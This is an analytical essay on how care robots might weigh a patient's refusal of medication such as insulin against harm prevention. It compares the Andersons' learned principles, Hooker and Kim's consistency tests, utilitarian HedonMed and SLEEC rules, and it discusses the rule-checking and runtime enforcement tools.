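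By 17:00, the robot has tried every contact she has agreed to, and it has few milder actions left. It can keep calling and keep the offer of insulin open, but more persuasion would mostly be pressure. An injection might prevent an emergency, but the robot would first have to know that the dose was safe and that she lacked capacity. So far, it has seen her give the same answer all day.

**20:00.** She is vomiting and breathing deeply, both signs of ketoacidosis. An injection at home is no longer enough. The robot calls an ambulance, and the crew can assess whether she is able to refuse it.

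On this timetable, forcing an injection could help only during the roughly three hours between the failed calls and the emergency. Calling an out-of-hours service at five would shorten that period. In type 2 diabetes, the same refusal might leave days for a nurse to ring back. An overdose leaves much less time. If the user gets hold of the pen at nine and injects a second dose of fast-acting insulin, her blood sugar may fall dangerously within an hour or two, so the robot should immediately bring her some sugar and call for help.

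## Learning the trade-off from ethicists' verdicts

If a home robot accepts a patient's refusal of insulin at eight in the morning but reports it at three in the afternoon, it needs a rule for when the danger outweighs the patient's wish to be left alone. W. D. Ross left such decisions to intuition. Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and her husband Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, wanted a rule that a machine could follow. They thought that ethicists already agree about many particular cases, so a program could infer the rule from those cases even if no ethicist had stated it.

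### Scoring a refusal

The Andersons began with one kind of dilemma. A doctor has recommended a treatment, a competent adult patient has rejected it, and the doctor can either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, they score both actions on three of Beauchamp and Childress's principles: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence and beneficence. A strong violation of a duty scores −2, a weaker one −1, an uninvolved duty 0, and a satisfied duty +1 or +2. They count allowing harm as a violation of nonmaleficence, so that score mostly measures harm prevention.

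In one example, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. He understands that he risks complications, which are unlikely to be severe.

| Action | Autonomy | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Try again | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Try again minus accept | −3 | +2 | +2 |

Accepting the refusal gets the full +2 for autonomy because the decision is fully autonomous. It gets −1 on each of the other two duties because the patient will suffer some avoidable harm and lose some benefit. Accepting therefore totals 0 and trying again totals 1, so a doctor who simply added up the scores would try again. But according to the Andersons, medical ethicists would accept the refusal. Their verdicts must therefore follow some rule other than adding up the scores.

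The patient's decision is either fully autonomous or not, and the harm and the lost benefit can each be absent, moderate or serious, which gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 possible combinations of scores. The Andersons gave their program the correct answers for four of them.

### The search for a rule

The program used inductive logic programming, a type of machine learning that searches for a logical rule that covers all the true examples of a relation and none of the false ones. Here the relation is "the first action is ethically preferable to the second". Each verdict is a true example, and swapping the two actions makes a false one, so four verdicts give eight examples.

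Let Δa, Δn and Δb be the first action's score minus the second's for autonomy, nonmaleficence and beneficence. The rule consists of clauses, each setting a minimum for one or more of these differences. The first action is preferable if the differences satisfy at least one clause.

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) illustrates the steps of the search with an example about cars that take control from their drivers. The same steps work for refusals of treatment. In the table below, the antibiotic case is the Andersons' own and the other three are invented. In the invented cases, the patient refuses out of irrational fear, so accepting the refusal scores only +1 for autonomy. Each difference is the preferred action's score minus the other action's.

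| Refused treatment | What is at stake | Preferred action | Δa | Δn | Δb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | Some harm, some benefit | Accept | +3 | −2 | −2 |
| Wound dressing | Some harm | Try again | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Hand cream | A little benefit | Accept | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Cataract operation | Great benefit | Try again | −2 | 0 | +4 |

The search starts with one clause whose minimums are all −4, the lowest possible difference. This clause makes every action preferable to every other, so it covers the false examples too. The program then raises the minimums until the false examples are excluded. The false antibiotic example is (−3, +2, +2), and raising the minimum for Δa to −2 excludes it while keeping the true one.

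This clause fails on the wound dressing, because the false example (+2, −2, 0) also has a Δa above −2. Requiring Δn ≥ −1 as well excludes that example, but it also excludes the true antibiotic example. The program therefore adds a separate clause, Δa ≥ 3, to cover the antibiotic again. The hand cream and the cataract operation force similar repairs, and the search ends with four clauses:

- Δa ≥ 3
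- Δn ≥ 1 and Δa ≥ −2
- Δb ≥ 3 and Δa ≥ −2
- Δn ≥ −1, Δb ≥ −3 and Δa ≥ −1

If the first action is "try again", Δa can only be −3 or −2. The doctor should then try again only if

Δa ≥ −2 and (Δn ≥ 1 or Δb ≥ 3).

The Andersons' program learned the principle that a doctor should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any harm or deprive the patient of a great benefit. In the antibiotic case, Δa is −3, so the doctor should accept the refusal. Under this principle, the doctor should try again in seven of the 18 combinations and accept the refusal in the other eleven.

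The Andersons report that the learned principle was also right about the 14 cases the program had not seen, judged by what they take to be the consensus of ethicists. This is less impressive than it sounds, because people make most of the moral judgments before the program starts learning. Once they have chosen three duties and a short scale for each, four well-chosen verdicts are enough to settle every other case, as the invented cases show.

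Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) built the principle into MedEthEx, an advisory program for health care workers. The worker answers questions about the case, and the program turns the answers into scores and gives advice with a justification. The worker is free to ignore the advice.

### EthEl

EthEl ("ethical eldercare system") acts on its own conclusions. It reminds a patient to take a medicine and decides whether a refusal is serious enough to report to an overseer, usually a doctor. The Andersons reused the MedEthEx principle by treating "notify the overseer" as equivalent to "try again".

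A robot that notifies an overseer goes further than a doctor who tries again with a patient. The patient can still answer the doctor, but the robot tells a third person about her health without giving her a chance to argue with the message.

In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons list what the overseer enters for each medicine: when the patient should take it, the most harm that skipping it could do, how long that harm would take to develop, the most good it could do, and how long before that good is lost. The robot uses these to calculate how its scores change over time. As the hours pass, reminding the patient increasingly satisfies the duties to prevent harm and do good, while staying silent increasingly violates them. The robot gives a reminder when reminding is preferable under the principle. If the patient ignores the reminder, the robot makes the same comparison between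 notifying and not notifying.

In that article, the principle has also lost a condition. MedEthEx challenged only refusals that were not fully autonomous. EthEl's patient is a competent adult, but the robot should still challenge her decision if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely set back her welfare. A later version in Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, makes this explicit. In the notation used above, the robot should notify if any of these holds:

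- Δn ≥ 1
- Δb ≥ 3
- Δn ≥ −1, Δb ≥ −3 and Δa ≥ −1

Autonomy appears only in the last condition. If notifying would prevent any harm, the robot notifies, whatever the autonomy scores are.

### Insulin and the vitamin

Suppose a user with type 1 diabetes refuses her insulin. Notifying scores +1 for preventing harm and −1 for autonomy, and staying silent scores the reverse. Δn is therefore 2, so under the later principle the robot should notify. If she refuses a vitamin instead, no harm is at stake and Δn is 0. Notifying might score +1 for benefit and staying silent −1, so Δb is 2, which is below the minimum of 3. Δa is −2, so the last condition also fails and the robot stays silent.

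The timing depends on what the overseer enters. Suppose the insulin is due at 8:00 and the doctor expects the greatest harm after 12 hours. If the harm grows evenly and the robot counts it once it reaches half its maximum, the robot notifies at 14:00. If the doctor enters 24 hours instead, it notifies at 20:00, by which time the user in the earlier timetable was vomiting and needed an ambulance. The doctor does not enter how long a nurse needs to reach the user, so whoever chooses the number of hours has to allow for that time. For the vitamin, the maximum harm is "none", however long the user goes without it.

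If she understands the danger and refuses for her own reasons, the two versions of the principle give different results. Under the MedEthEx principle, Δa is −3 and the robot never notifies anyone, even when she is gravely ill. Under the later principle, it notifies someone at 14:00. The later principle seems better for insulin, since a nurse can assess whether she has the capacity to refuse and cannot force treatment on her if she does.

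But the later principle goes too far with minor harms. Its scale for harm runs only from −1 to +1, so a stiff knee after a skipped painkiller gets the same score as ketoacidosis, and the robot would message the doctor in either case.

Neither version would inject her by force. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Towards a Principle-Based Healthcare Agent*, explain in a note that they left the maximum violation of autonomy out of the scores because they would not force a patient to accept treatment. This limit is sensible, but the Andersons imposed it when they decided which actions to compare, and the program did not learn it from ethicists' verdicts. Her request for a second dose is also outside the principle, because bringing the pen and withholding it are not among EthEl's actions.

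### The Nao demonstration and GenEth

By 2010 the Andersons had put the principle into Nao, a humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. *The ethical robot* (Buckley and Eckhardt, 2010) describes Nao as toddler-sized. Nao could find a patient who was due a reminder, bring the medicine, talk to the patient and e-mail the overseer if necessary. As far as the Andersons knew, Nao was the first robot to use an ethical principle to choose its actions. It had only a few actions to choose from, such as reminding the patient again or accepting the refusal.

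The Andersons also imagined a fuller version of EthEl that works in an assisted living facility and re-ranks all its possible actions whenever something changes. In their example, a resident in the middle of a conversation tells the robot that he will take his medicine later. The medicine would only make him more comfortable, so the robot accepts the delay and continues its rounds. Later, when a doctor has indicated that the resident will soon be in severe pain without the medicine, the robot reminds him again, explains why, and finds a nurse when he ignores the reminder.

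A robot with so many tasks needs more duties than the three in MedEthEx. GenEth, the Andersons' general-purpose program, builds its list of duties in a dialogue with an ethicist. The ethicist enters a case, says which action is preferable, and names the ethically relevant features of each action, such as harm or respect for autonomy. GenEth infers a duty to maximise a feature if it is present in the preferred action, and to minimise it if it is present in the rejected one.

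Contradictions between verdicts are useful because they reveal omissions in the case descriptions that a designer might otherwise miss. Suppose the ethicist describes a refused vitamin and refused insulin in the same way, as a loss of benefit to a patient who said no, but wants the robot to notify only about the insulin. GenEth detects that two cases with the same description have opposite verdicts. The ethicist then has to add a feature that distinguishes them, such as harm, or widen the scale so that a great loss of benefit scores differently from a small one.

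To check GenEth's principles, the Andersons devised an "Ethical Turing Test", which compares a machine's answers to moral dilemmas with an ethicist's. Ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88 percent.

### Whether the verdicts are good evidence

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim object that an intuition is not an argument. If somebody asks why the robot should not press a patient about a comfort medicine, the only justification for the learned principle is that it fits the training verdicts, and the only support for those is that experts found them correct. The Andersons took those verdicts from Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, whose view that riskier choices require a higher standard of capacity is disputed. Hooker and Kim also cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details change people's intuitions. They doubt that professional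 ethicists do better, but admit that the review they rely on compares ethicists' beliefs with their behavior and doesn't test their intuitions.

The Andersons reply that people who have thought long and deeply about ethics are better judges than most. They also model their method on John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium", in which a person generalises from particular judgments, tests the result on new cases, and revises it. The method partly answers the objection, because people can examine and reject an explicit principle more easily than an unstated intuition. But testing the principle on more verdicts from the same experts will not expose a mistake they all share.

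Hooker and Kim also object that the score for violating someone's autonomy would have to depend on how many people profit from the violation, which it should not. Suppose a company has an innocent manager imprisoned to please its shareholders. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one unit of benefit, the violation of her autonomy has to score −10,001 to prevent this, but −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. This is a good objection to adding up scores, which the MedEthEx principle does not do. Under that principle, no benefit, however large, makes an action with Δa below −2 preferable. The objection does apply to the later medication principle, because there a large enough Δb is sufficient by itself.

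Hooker and Kim would derive a robot's rules from consistency instead of ethicists' verdicts. They treat an action as a plan of the form "if reasons C hold, do A", and require the plan to pass three tests. First, the agent must be able to rationally believe that its reasons would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. For instance, somebody who steals a watch because the shop is unguarded fails this test, since shops would lock up their watches if everyone did that. Second, the plan must not interfere with other people's plans. Third, it must produce at least as much expected utility as any alternative that passes the other two tests.

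They write the tests in modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. □S means that it would be irrational for the agent to deny S, and P(S) means that S is physically possible. The robot's plan C ⇒ A violates the autonomy of a person with the plan C′ ⇒ A′ if

□P(C ∧ C′) ∧ □(A interferes with A′).

The robot's programmer has to believe that both sets of reasons could hold at once and that the robot's action would then block the person's action.

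On this definition, notifying a supervisor does not in itself violate a patient's autonomy. She may prefer that nobody knows, but a preference is not a plan, and the message does not stop her from doing anything. It would do so if the care home restricted her privileges after a refusal, perhaps by not letting her go out alone. Hooker and Kim's solution is informed consent. Let I mean that she has consented to notification and T that she has taken the medicine. The robot's rule is

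I ∧ ¬T ⇒ notify.

A resident who knows the rule can plan to go out if she has taken her medicine (T), or if she has not taken it and never consented (¬I ∧ ¬T). Neither condition can hold when she has consented and not taken it (I ∧ ¬T), so the rule interferes with neither plan. If the robot notified without consent, it would interfere with the second plan, and Hooker and Kim call such a policy unethical.

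For the home robot, this means asking the user, before any dose is missed, whether it may report a missed dose, which is better than inferring the answer from ethicists' opinions about other patients. The same rule would cover both the vitamin and the insulin. Only the utility test would distinguish them, presumably because a nurse's visit over a missed vitamin would achieve too little to be worthwhile.

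However, the definition of autonomy is too narrow. Under it, a robot could tell all of a woman's neighbours about her diabetes without violating her autonomy, as long as none of them then interfered with her plans. The method also needs human judgment about more than facts, contrary to what Hooker and Kim say. Consent counts only if she had realistic alternatives to giving it, and deciding which alternatives are realistic enough for someone who cannot manage alone is partly a moral judgment.

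### A utilitarian robot

Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, accept much of the method but reject the theory behind it. The Andersons prefer Ross's duties partly because they allow for "needed exceptions". Lucas and Comstock think this begs the question, since a moral theory should determine which exceptions are justified instead of taking them as data. They propose a robot called HedonMed that follows satisficing hedonistic act utilitarianism. It looks for actions whose expected effect on everyone's happiness is good enough, not necessarily the best possible. HedonMed gives weight to respect for autonomy because feeling in control makes people happier. Lucas and Comstock claim that their theory and the Andersons' lead to the same verdict about when to override an elderly patient's autonomy in the medication case.

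The similarity depends partly on how Lucas and Comstock read EthEl. They describe it as adding up each action's scores. An hour after the medicine was due, reminding the patient has a total score of −1 and staying silent has a total of 2, so EthEl waits. When the danger is greatest, reminding scores 2 for nonmaleficence, 2 for beneficence and −1 for autonomy, a total of 3, so EthEl reminds her. The Andersons describe minimums instead, and the antibiotic case showed that these can give a different answer from a sum. If staying silent keeps its autonomy score of 2, Δa is −3, and the MedEthEx principle would never allow a reminder.

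If the verdicts match, this shows only that two theories agree about an easy case. Lucas and Comstock expect the theories to diverge when a competent patient refuses treatment. They think EthEl would never override a fully autonomous patient, whereas HedonMed would do so on the rare occasions when her welfare required it. Refused insulin could be one of those occasions, because being held down for a few minutes may reduce her happiness less than dying would. Lucas and Comstock say that no informed, reasonable person would accept a violation of her autonomy that was not in her best interests overall, but this doesn't rule out violations that are, so utilitarianism leads to hard paternalism here.

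Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, recall that their early work used a similar theory, hedonistic act utilitarianism, to show that a program could compute the right action. They gave it up because it can justify sacrificing one person for a greater total good. Lucas and Comstock also concede that HedonMed would start from the same expert judgments as EthEl and that it needs technology that does not yet exist. Until its calculations can replace those judgments, HedonMed would rely on the intuitions that Lucas and Comstock criticise.

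### Disagreement and the choice of scores

The method depends on ethicists agreeing about enough cases. The Andersons give three replies to the worry that ethicists may not. First, ethicists agree about a great deal, including that slavery is wrong, although disputes such as the one over abortion attract attention. Second, when ethicists disagree, writing down the features and scores can show exactly where. Third, a machine should not act in situations where ethicists cannot agree on how it should behave.

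The last reply works for a robot that has not yet gone on sale, but not for one that is already alone with a user who is refusing insulin, because, as Hooker and Kim point out, not making a choice is itself a choice. If the robot's notification function is switched off because experts disagree about whether it should notify someone, nobody will know about the missed dose. The Andersons' advice would have to mean not leaving the robot alone with such a user in the first place.

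Even if every ethicist agreed on the principle, somebody would still have to choose the scores for each patient. For example, a woman might refuse treatment by saying that she cannot face another injection. One doctor might interpret this as a considered decision and give accepting it +2 for autonomy, while another might interpret it as an irrational fear of needles and give accepting it +1. The lower score changes Δa from −3 to −2, which switches the MedEthEx principle's recommendation from accepting her refusal to challenging it. The doctors' interpretations of what she said, rather than the learned rule, therefore resolve the conflict between respect for autonomy and harm prevention in this case.

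Lucas and Comstock observe that any machine ethics, including theirs, has to put numbers on values, and they compare this to rating one's pain from 1 to 10. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a patient is the best judge of her own pain, whereas a doctor or a robot would be scoring her autonomy for her. The Andersons can fairly reply that explicit scores are easier to challenge than a hunch. The patient could dispute the +1 by saying that she has hated needles for forty years and has thought about it a great deal, but only if somebody shows her the score before the robot acts on it.

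### The approach by 2026

Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) applied the method to a simulated and a real eldercare robot. In 2022, however, Ramanayake and Nallur found no evidence of ethical reasoning in any commercial care robot.

Every new kind of decision requires new cases, new scores and another round of agreement among ethicists. A principle learned from missed medicines does not settle whether the robot should bring a second dose of insulin or a third glass of wine. Learning from verdicts is also indirect if the experts can simply state the rule. In 2025, Townsend and colleagues used rules stated by experts instead.

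## Writing the trade-off as rules with exceptions

An experienced nurse might tell a new colleague, "If she refuses a tablet, leave it, unless it's the insulin, in which case ring me." The colleague can follow this rule without a theory of autonomy. The patient can also read it and object to it, which is harder with the minimum scores that the Andersons' program learned. In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) set out a method for writing such rules for robots. They call them SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms the rules express.

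### From principles to a rule

Their example is a robot that helps someone get dressed at home. The Normative Requirements Repository's *DressAssist (Assisted-Care Dressing)* describes the same kind of robot and adds medication reminders to its duties. The robot's stakeholders write the rules. They may include users, carers, clinicians, lawyers, ethicists and engineers, and they work in five stages:

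1. They choose the principles that matter for this robot, such as autonomy, privacy and nonmaleficence.
2. They find something concrete to stand for each principle and match it to what the robot can do. For example, consent can stand for autonomy, and a robot with voice recognition can hear consent. They then write a preliminary rule.
3. They look for ways in which obeying the rule could violate a principle.
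4. If two principles conflict, they decide which matters more in this situation.
5. They add an exception to the rule, note which principles it helps or harms, and return to stage 3 with the new version.

In the example, the preliminary rule is that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to. This respects her autonomy, but she may be undressed, so the stakeholders add an exception to protect her privacy. If she is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and tells her why. The refusal could upset her, which is also a harm, so they add another exception that the robot opens the curtains anyway if she is highly distressed. The stakeholders stop when another round seems unlikely to improve the rule.

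Oddly, under the finished rule the robot keeps the curtains closed for a woman who calmly says she knows she is undressed and wants daylight, but opens them for a woman who screams. The privacy at stake is each woman's own, so she should be able to give it up. Respect for autonomy would make the robot's answer depend on whether she understands the situation, not on how upset she is. Another round could add "unless she confirms that she doesn't mind", but only if someone taking part thinks of it.

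### Exceptions and missing information

SLEEC rules have the general form "when A then B unless C". Such a rule is defeasible, meaning it applies by default but an exception can set it aside. The exception C is called a defeater.

A robot that reasons with defeasible rules must sometimes withdraw a conclusion when it learns something new. For example, it may hear a patient refuse her vitamin and conclude that it should do nothing, then find that she has refused ten times in a row and conclude that it should tell someone. Classical logic does not allow this, because new information never removes a conclusion that already follows. Logics that do allow it are called non-monotonic, and Horty's theory of default reasons is one example.

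Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, show that classical logic is enough once a rule is finished. They translate "φ unless ψ, in which case χ" as

(¬ψ → φ) ∧ (ψ → χ).

For the curtains, let a mean that the user asks, u that she is undressed and h that she is highly distressed. Let o be the duty to open the curtains, n the duty to keep them closed and s the duty to explain. The whole rule is then

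(a ∧ ¬u → o) ∧ (a ∧ u ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ u ∧ h → o).

The words "in which case" are necessary because "unless" alone does not specify what happens when the exception applies. Troquard and colleagues give the example "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome", which does not imply that she misses the meeting if she is in Rome, since she could join remotely. Similarly, a robot given the rule "give the insulin unless she refuses" has no instruction for what to do when she refuses.

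The choice between classical and non-monotonic logic matters if the robot lacks information. Compare two rules for a robot that can inject:

- Leave the refusal in force, unless she lacks capacity, in which case inject.
- Inject, unless she has capacity, in which case leave the refusal in force.

In classical logic, these rules are equivalent, and a robot that does not know whether she has capacity cannot derive either duty. If they are defaults, the same robot leaves her alone under the first rule and injects her under the second. The legal presumption of capacity supports the first rule. Troquard and colleagues suggest running SLEEC rules in programming languages such as Prolog, which can treat a statement as false if the program cannot prove it. The designer's choice of default can therefore determine what a robot does in practice, even after a translation into classical logic.

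### The decision ladder

In 2025, Townsend and colleagues applied defeasible rules to a care robot whose user refuses medicine. They use insulin as an example of a critical medicine and a vitamin tablet as an example of a non-critical one. They map the robot's choice on a decision ladder, a diagram that engineers use to break a decision into steps. On the left side, the decision-maker notices something, gathers information and works out what is going on. At the top, the decision-maker compares the options with its goals. On the right side, it turns the chosen option into tasks and carries them out.

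The ladder builds on Jens Rasmussen's distinction between three levels of human performance. In skill-based behavior, people act automatically. In rule-based behavior, they apply a stored rule to a familiar situation, and in knowledge-based behavior, they work out the consequences of different options in an unfamiliar one. Townsend and colleagues compare machines with people on this scale. A brake light that comes on when the driver presses the pedal works at the skill level, and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, works at the rule level. Townsend and colleagues leave the moral choice to people because it requires knowledge-based behavior, which machines are not yet capable of.

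In the medication case, a timer goes off and the robot tells the user that her medicine is due. If she refuses it, the robot checks whether the medicine is critical. People have already decided that preventing harm takes priority for critical medicines and respecting autonomy for non-critical ones. The robot therefore gives a critical medicine, calling for backup if necessary, and accepts the refusal of a non-critical one. These two paths become four when the rules also include the timing of critical medicines and the number of times the user has refused non-critical ones.

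This structure has an advantage over adding up scores because it lets one factor determine how much another matters. Townsend and colleagues cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who argued that morally relevant factors do not make separate contributions that can simply be added. Urgency, for example, matters a great deal for insulin and hardly at all for a vitamin. In the ladder, urgency therefore counts only if the medicine is critical.

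People set the priorities, but the robot must still determine which situation it is in, and that can be the harder moral question. Insulin may be critical for a patient with type 1 diabetes whose blood sugar is rising, but dangerous for the same patient an hour after a full dose. If someone labels insulin "critical" when the robot is installed, the robot will give harm prevention priority in both situations.

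### Choosing behind a veil

To help stakeholders set priorities fairly, Townsend and colleagues suggest John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will occupy. A nurse helping to write the medication rules would have to consider that she might be the patient who refuses, and the patient's daughter would have to consider that she might be the nurse who gets the call. Townsend and colleagues cite experiments by Weidinger and McKee in which people behind such a veil were more likely to favor the worst-off.

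The veil helps keep self-interest out of the rules, such as a manufacturer's fear of lawsuits or a hospital's wish for fewer night calls. It is less helpful for choosing between autonomy and harm prevention, because the participants would first have to agree on who is worst off. If they decide it is the confused patient who dies after the robot accepts her refusal of insulin, they will favor forcing insulin on people, even if most refusals are competent. If they think being held down by a machine can be worse than illness, they may favor letting patients refuse. Rawls's own veil also hides people's values from them, and a competent refusal of insulin may depend on those values.

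Nobody has yet tried the procedure on this case. Townsend and colleagues leave interviews with stakeholders to future work, so their four rules are illustrations and do not come from a consultation. They list patients at one point among the people who should help set the priorities, but in their discussion they identify the stakeholders as medical professionals such as doctors, nurses and carers. If patients do not take part, clinicians have to guess what patients would have said.

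### Four rules for a refused medicine

Townsend and colleagues first state their rules in English:

1. If the medicine is critical and the urgency is high, give it and call support immediately.
2. If the medicine is critical and the urgency is moderate or low, stand off for two hours before giving it and calling support.
3. If the medicine is non-critical, do not give it, and count the consecutive refusals.
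4. If the medicine is non-critical and the count is ten, advise or call support and reset the counter.

Two short programs in a language for SLEEC rules each combine a default with its exception. Under the first, if a conflict arises over a critical medicine, the robot must give it and call support within one minute, or within two hours if the urgency is below medium. Under the second, if a conflict arises over a non-critical medicine, the robot must add one to a count of refusals, unless there have been at least ten attempts, in which case it must call support and reset the count.

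Take the woman with type 1 diabetes who refuses her insulin at 8:00. Townsend and colleagues mention insulin as an example for rule 1, so assume that its urgency is high. The robot then has until 8:01 to inject her, which leaves little time even to ask why she is refusing. Ketoacidosis may take most of a day to develop, however, so a clinician could reasonably enter a lower urgency. The English rules and the program then give different answers:

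| Urgency | English rules | Program |
|---|---|---|
| High | Inject immediately | Inject by 8:01 |
| Moderate | Inject after standing off until 10:00 | Inject by 8:01 |
| Low | Inject after standing off until 10:00 | Inject by 10:00 |

If the urgency is moderate, no robot can follow both the English rule and the program. If it is low, a robot can follow both only by injecting her at exactly 10:00. The decision ladder supports the program's two-hour deadline, since it allows the robot to offer the medicine again at any time within the two hours, so the English rule is probably wrong about waiting. The program is wrong about moderate urgency, because its exception should cover any urgency below high.

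The difference would matter to the patient. If the robot stands off, nobody bothers her for two hours, but a deadline lets it use that time to try to persuade her and allows it to inject her after five minutes.

The program also treats giving the medicine and calling support as a single event, so the robot cannot call a nurse and leave the injection to her. On the ladder, by contrast, the robot can do one or the other when the medicine is less urgent. Defining two separate events would let the robot escalate without an override.

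If she refuses the vitamin instead, the second program makes the robot add one to the count. Rule 3 also forbids the robot to give her the vitamin, but the program does not. A robot that recorded her refusal and then hid the vitamin in her porridge would have obeyed the program. The program defines an event for giving the medicine, but its rule does not use it. The repair is simple, because the language allows a rule to prohibit an event.

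Rule 3 counts consecutive refusals, but nothing in the program resets the counter when she takes a tablet. Unless other software resets it, a woman who skips her vitamin every Sunday will reach ten refusals in ten weeks. If the robot checks the count before adding the latest refusal, it will not call until the eleventh.

It is also unclear what the support team should do then. Rule 4 only tells the robot to advise or call the team, but Townsend and colleagues write in the accompanying text that the team then needs to give her the medicine. Her tenth refusal is at least as clear as her first, so a nurse should probably ask whether she still wants the vitamin on her prescription. A call could still be useful if she is refusing because of another problem, such as depression or difficulty swallowing.

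### Overriding without asking about capacity

The most serious problem is that the first program ignores capacity. It checks whether the medicine is critical and how urgent it is, but not whether the patient understands her refusal, has eaten or has already injected herself. The robot would therefore inject a competent woman who has a legal right to refuse, and could give a double dose to one who has already had her insulin. The exception for low urgency only postpones the deadline, after which the robot still injects her.

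The trigger is also too vague. The program starts when the robot identifies a conflict, which here means that the user has refused her medicine. But she and the robot are also in conflict when she asks for a second dose and the robot declines. If the software registered that as a conflict over a critical medicine, the program would require the robot to give her the overdose. A trigger called "user refuses medicine" would avoid this.

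Townsend and colleagues call their case hypothetical and somewhat straightforward, and accept that a real robot might have to assess the user's emotional or cognitive state. They also warn against always ranking harm prevention above autonomy, because the harm may be negligible and the infringement of autonomy serious. They don't claim that the choices in their rules are morally right. Their method lets people add new defeaters as they come up, but it can't guarantee that anyone has found them all. These limits are reasonable for a demonstration of how to write rules, but they mean that nobody should install these particular rules in a robot.

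Another round of the 2022 method could produce something better. One possible version is:

- When the user refuses a medicine, record the refusal,
- unless the medicine is critical, in which case also tell her what the robot knows and offer it again later,
- unless a nurse must set out soon to arrive in time, in which case tell her and call the nurse.

A separate rule would forbid the robot to give any medicine the user is refusing. It has to be separate because an exception replaces the original response, so a prohibition in the first line would be lost as soon as an exception applied. With these rules, the robot records the refused vitamin and leaves her alone. At 8:00 it gives her the facts about the insulin she is refusing, and in the afternoon it calls a nurse. The robot does more for her to prevent harm, but it may not use force. The rules still need an exception for when no nurse answers,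 and probably others that will become obvious only after something goes wrong.

### Checking rules for conflicts

Adding the prohibition without deleting the first program would give the robot contradictory instructions. Such a contradiction is easy to spot among three rules, but harder among thirty that lawyers, nurses and engineers have written separately. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes two tools that check for such problems.

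SLEEC-TK compares rules in pairs. It translates them into a mathematical language in which time passes in ticks, and a program called a model checker searches the possible sequences of events. Two rules conflict if no robot could always obey both. A rule is redundant if obeying the other always satisfies it too. For example, a rule to call a nurse within an hour after someone refuses insulin is redundant if another rule requires the call within a minute.

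Calinescu and colleagues illustrate a conflict with a home robot that supports people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. If it finds the user on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, unless she does not agree to the call, in which case it must not call for four minutes. A different rule requires a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Suppose that she falls at 8:00 and doesn't want help, and the smoke alarm goes off 30 seconds later. The robot must call by 8:02:30 but may not call until 8:04. (Calinescu and colleagues give the ban as three minutes in their discussion, but the rules would conflict then too.)

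They suggest shortening the ban to one minute, so that the robot can call between 8:01 and 8:02:30. This removes the conflict but weakens her refusal even when there is no fire. After one minute, the rule no longer stops the robot from calling an ambulance for a competent woman who would rather get up by herself. An exception for smoke alarms would be better, because it would leave her other refusals intact, and a fire can also endanger her neighbours. Calinescu and colleagues themselves describe a safeguard in the running robot that gives the smoke alarm priority. A model checker can find the conflict, but both repairs would pass its check.

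The other tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, analyses all the rules together. It can show that they fail to prevent something the stakeholders want to avoid, or that they prevent something the robot must be able to do. In the example, the rule about falls treats a lack of consent as a refusal. An unconscious woman cannot consent, so the robot would never call for help. The repaired rule bans the call only if she is responsive, so the robot must be able to ask whether she is okay and recognise an answer. The same mistake would be dangerous with insulin. A user who says nothing when the robot offers her the pen has not refused it, and her silence may be a sign of low blood sugar.

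Neither tool would have caught the problems in the medication programs automatically. One program applies only to critical medicines and the other only to non-critical ones, so they do not conflict. LEGOS-SLEEC could report that the rules allow the robot to inject a competent woman against her will, but only if someone had listed this as an outcome to avoid and defined capacity as a fact for the robot to check.

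Engineers can also check a model of the robot's behavior against its rules. In one example, the robot finishes fetching ingredients for a pasta dish before it responds to a fall. The checker returns a sequence of events in which the robot takes five minutes to call for help, when the rule allows four.

If stakeholders cannot agree on a set of rules, or the robot would need an ability that is not technically feasible, Calinescu and colleagues recommend cancelling the project and count this as a good outcome. They also allow designers to remove a capability that causes moral problems, which is a sensible way to deal with the injecting arm. If forced injection is permissible only when the patient lacks capacity, and no robot can reliably assess capacity, the maker should leave out the ability to inject a person who resists.

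Calinescu and colleagues propose their process for AI agents in general, including telehealth chatbots, but they report no measurements of how well it works. One problem they leave open is how to handle different timescales. Consent may need renewing only after days or weeks, while a robot updates its decisions several times a second. Engineers therefore have to define when a refusal counts as a new one. Otherwise, a robot that registers the same "no" in every update could count a single refusal of a vitamin as ten.

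### Enforcing rules while the robot runs

A consistent set of rules has no effect if the robot's other software doesn't follow it. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* presents SLEEC@run.time, a separate program that monitors a robot and intervenes when a rule applies. One component turns sensor readings into conditions such as "the room is too warm". Another evaluates the rules to determine the robot's obligations, and a third translates those into tasks that override the robot's planned ones. Because the rules are separate from the robot's ordinary software, people can change them while the robot is running.

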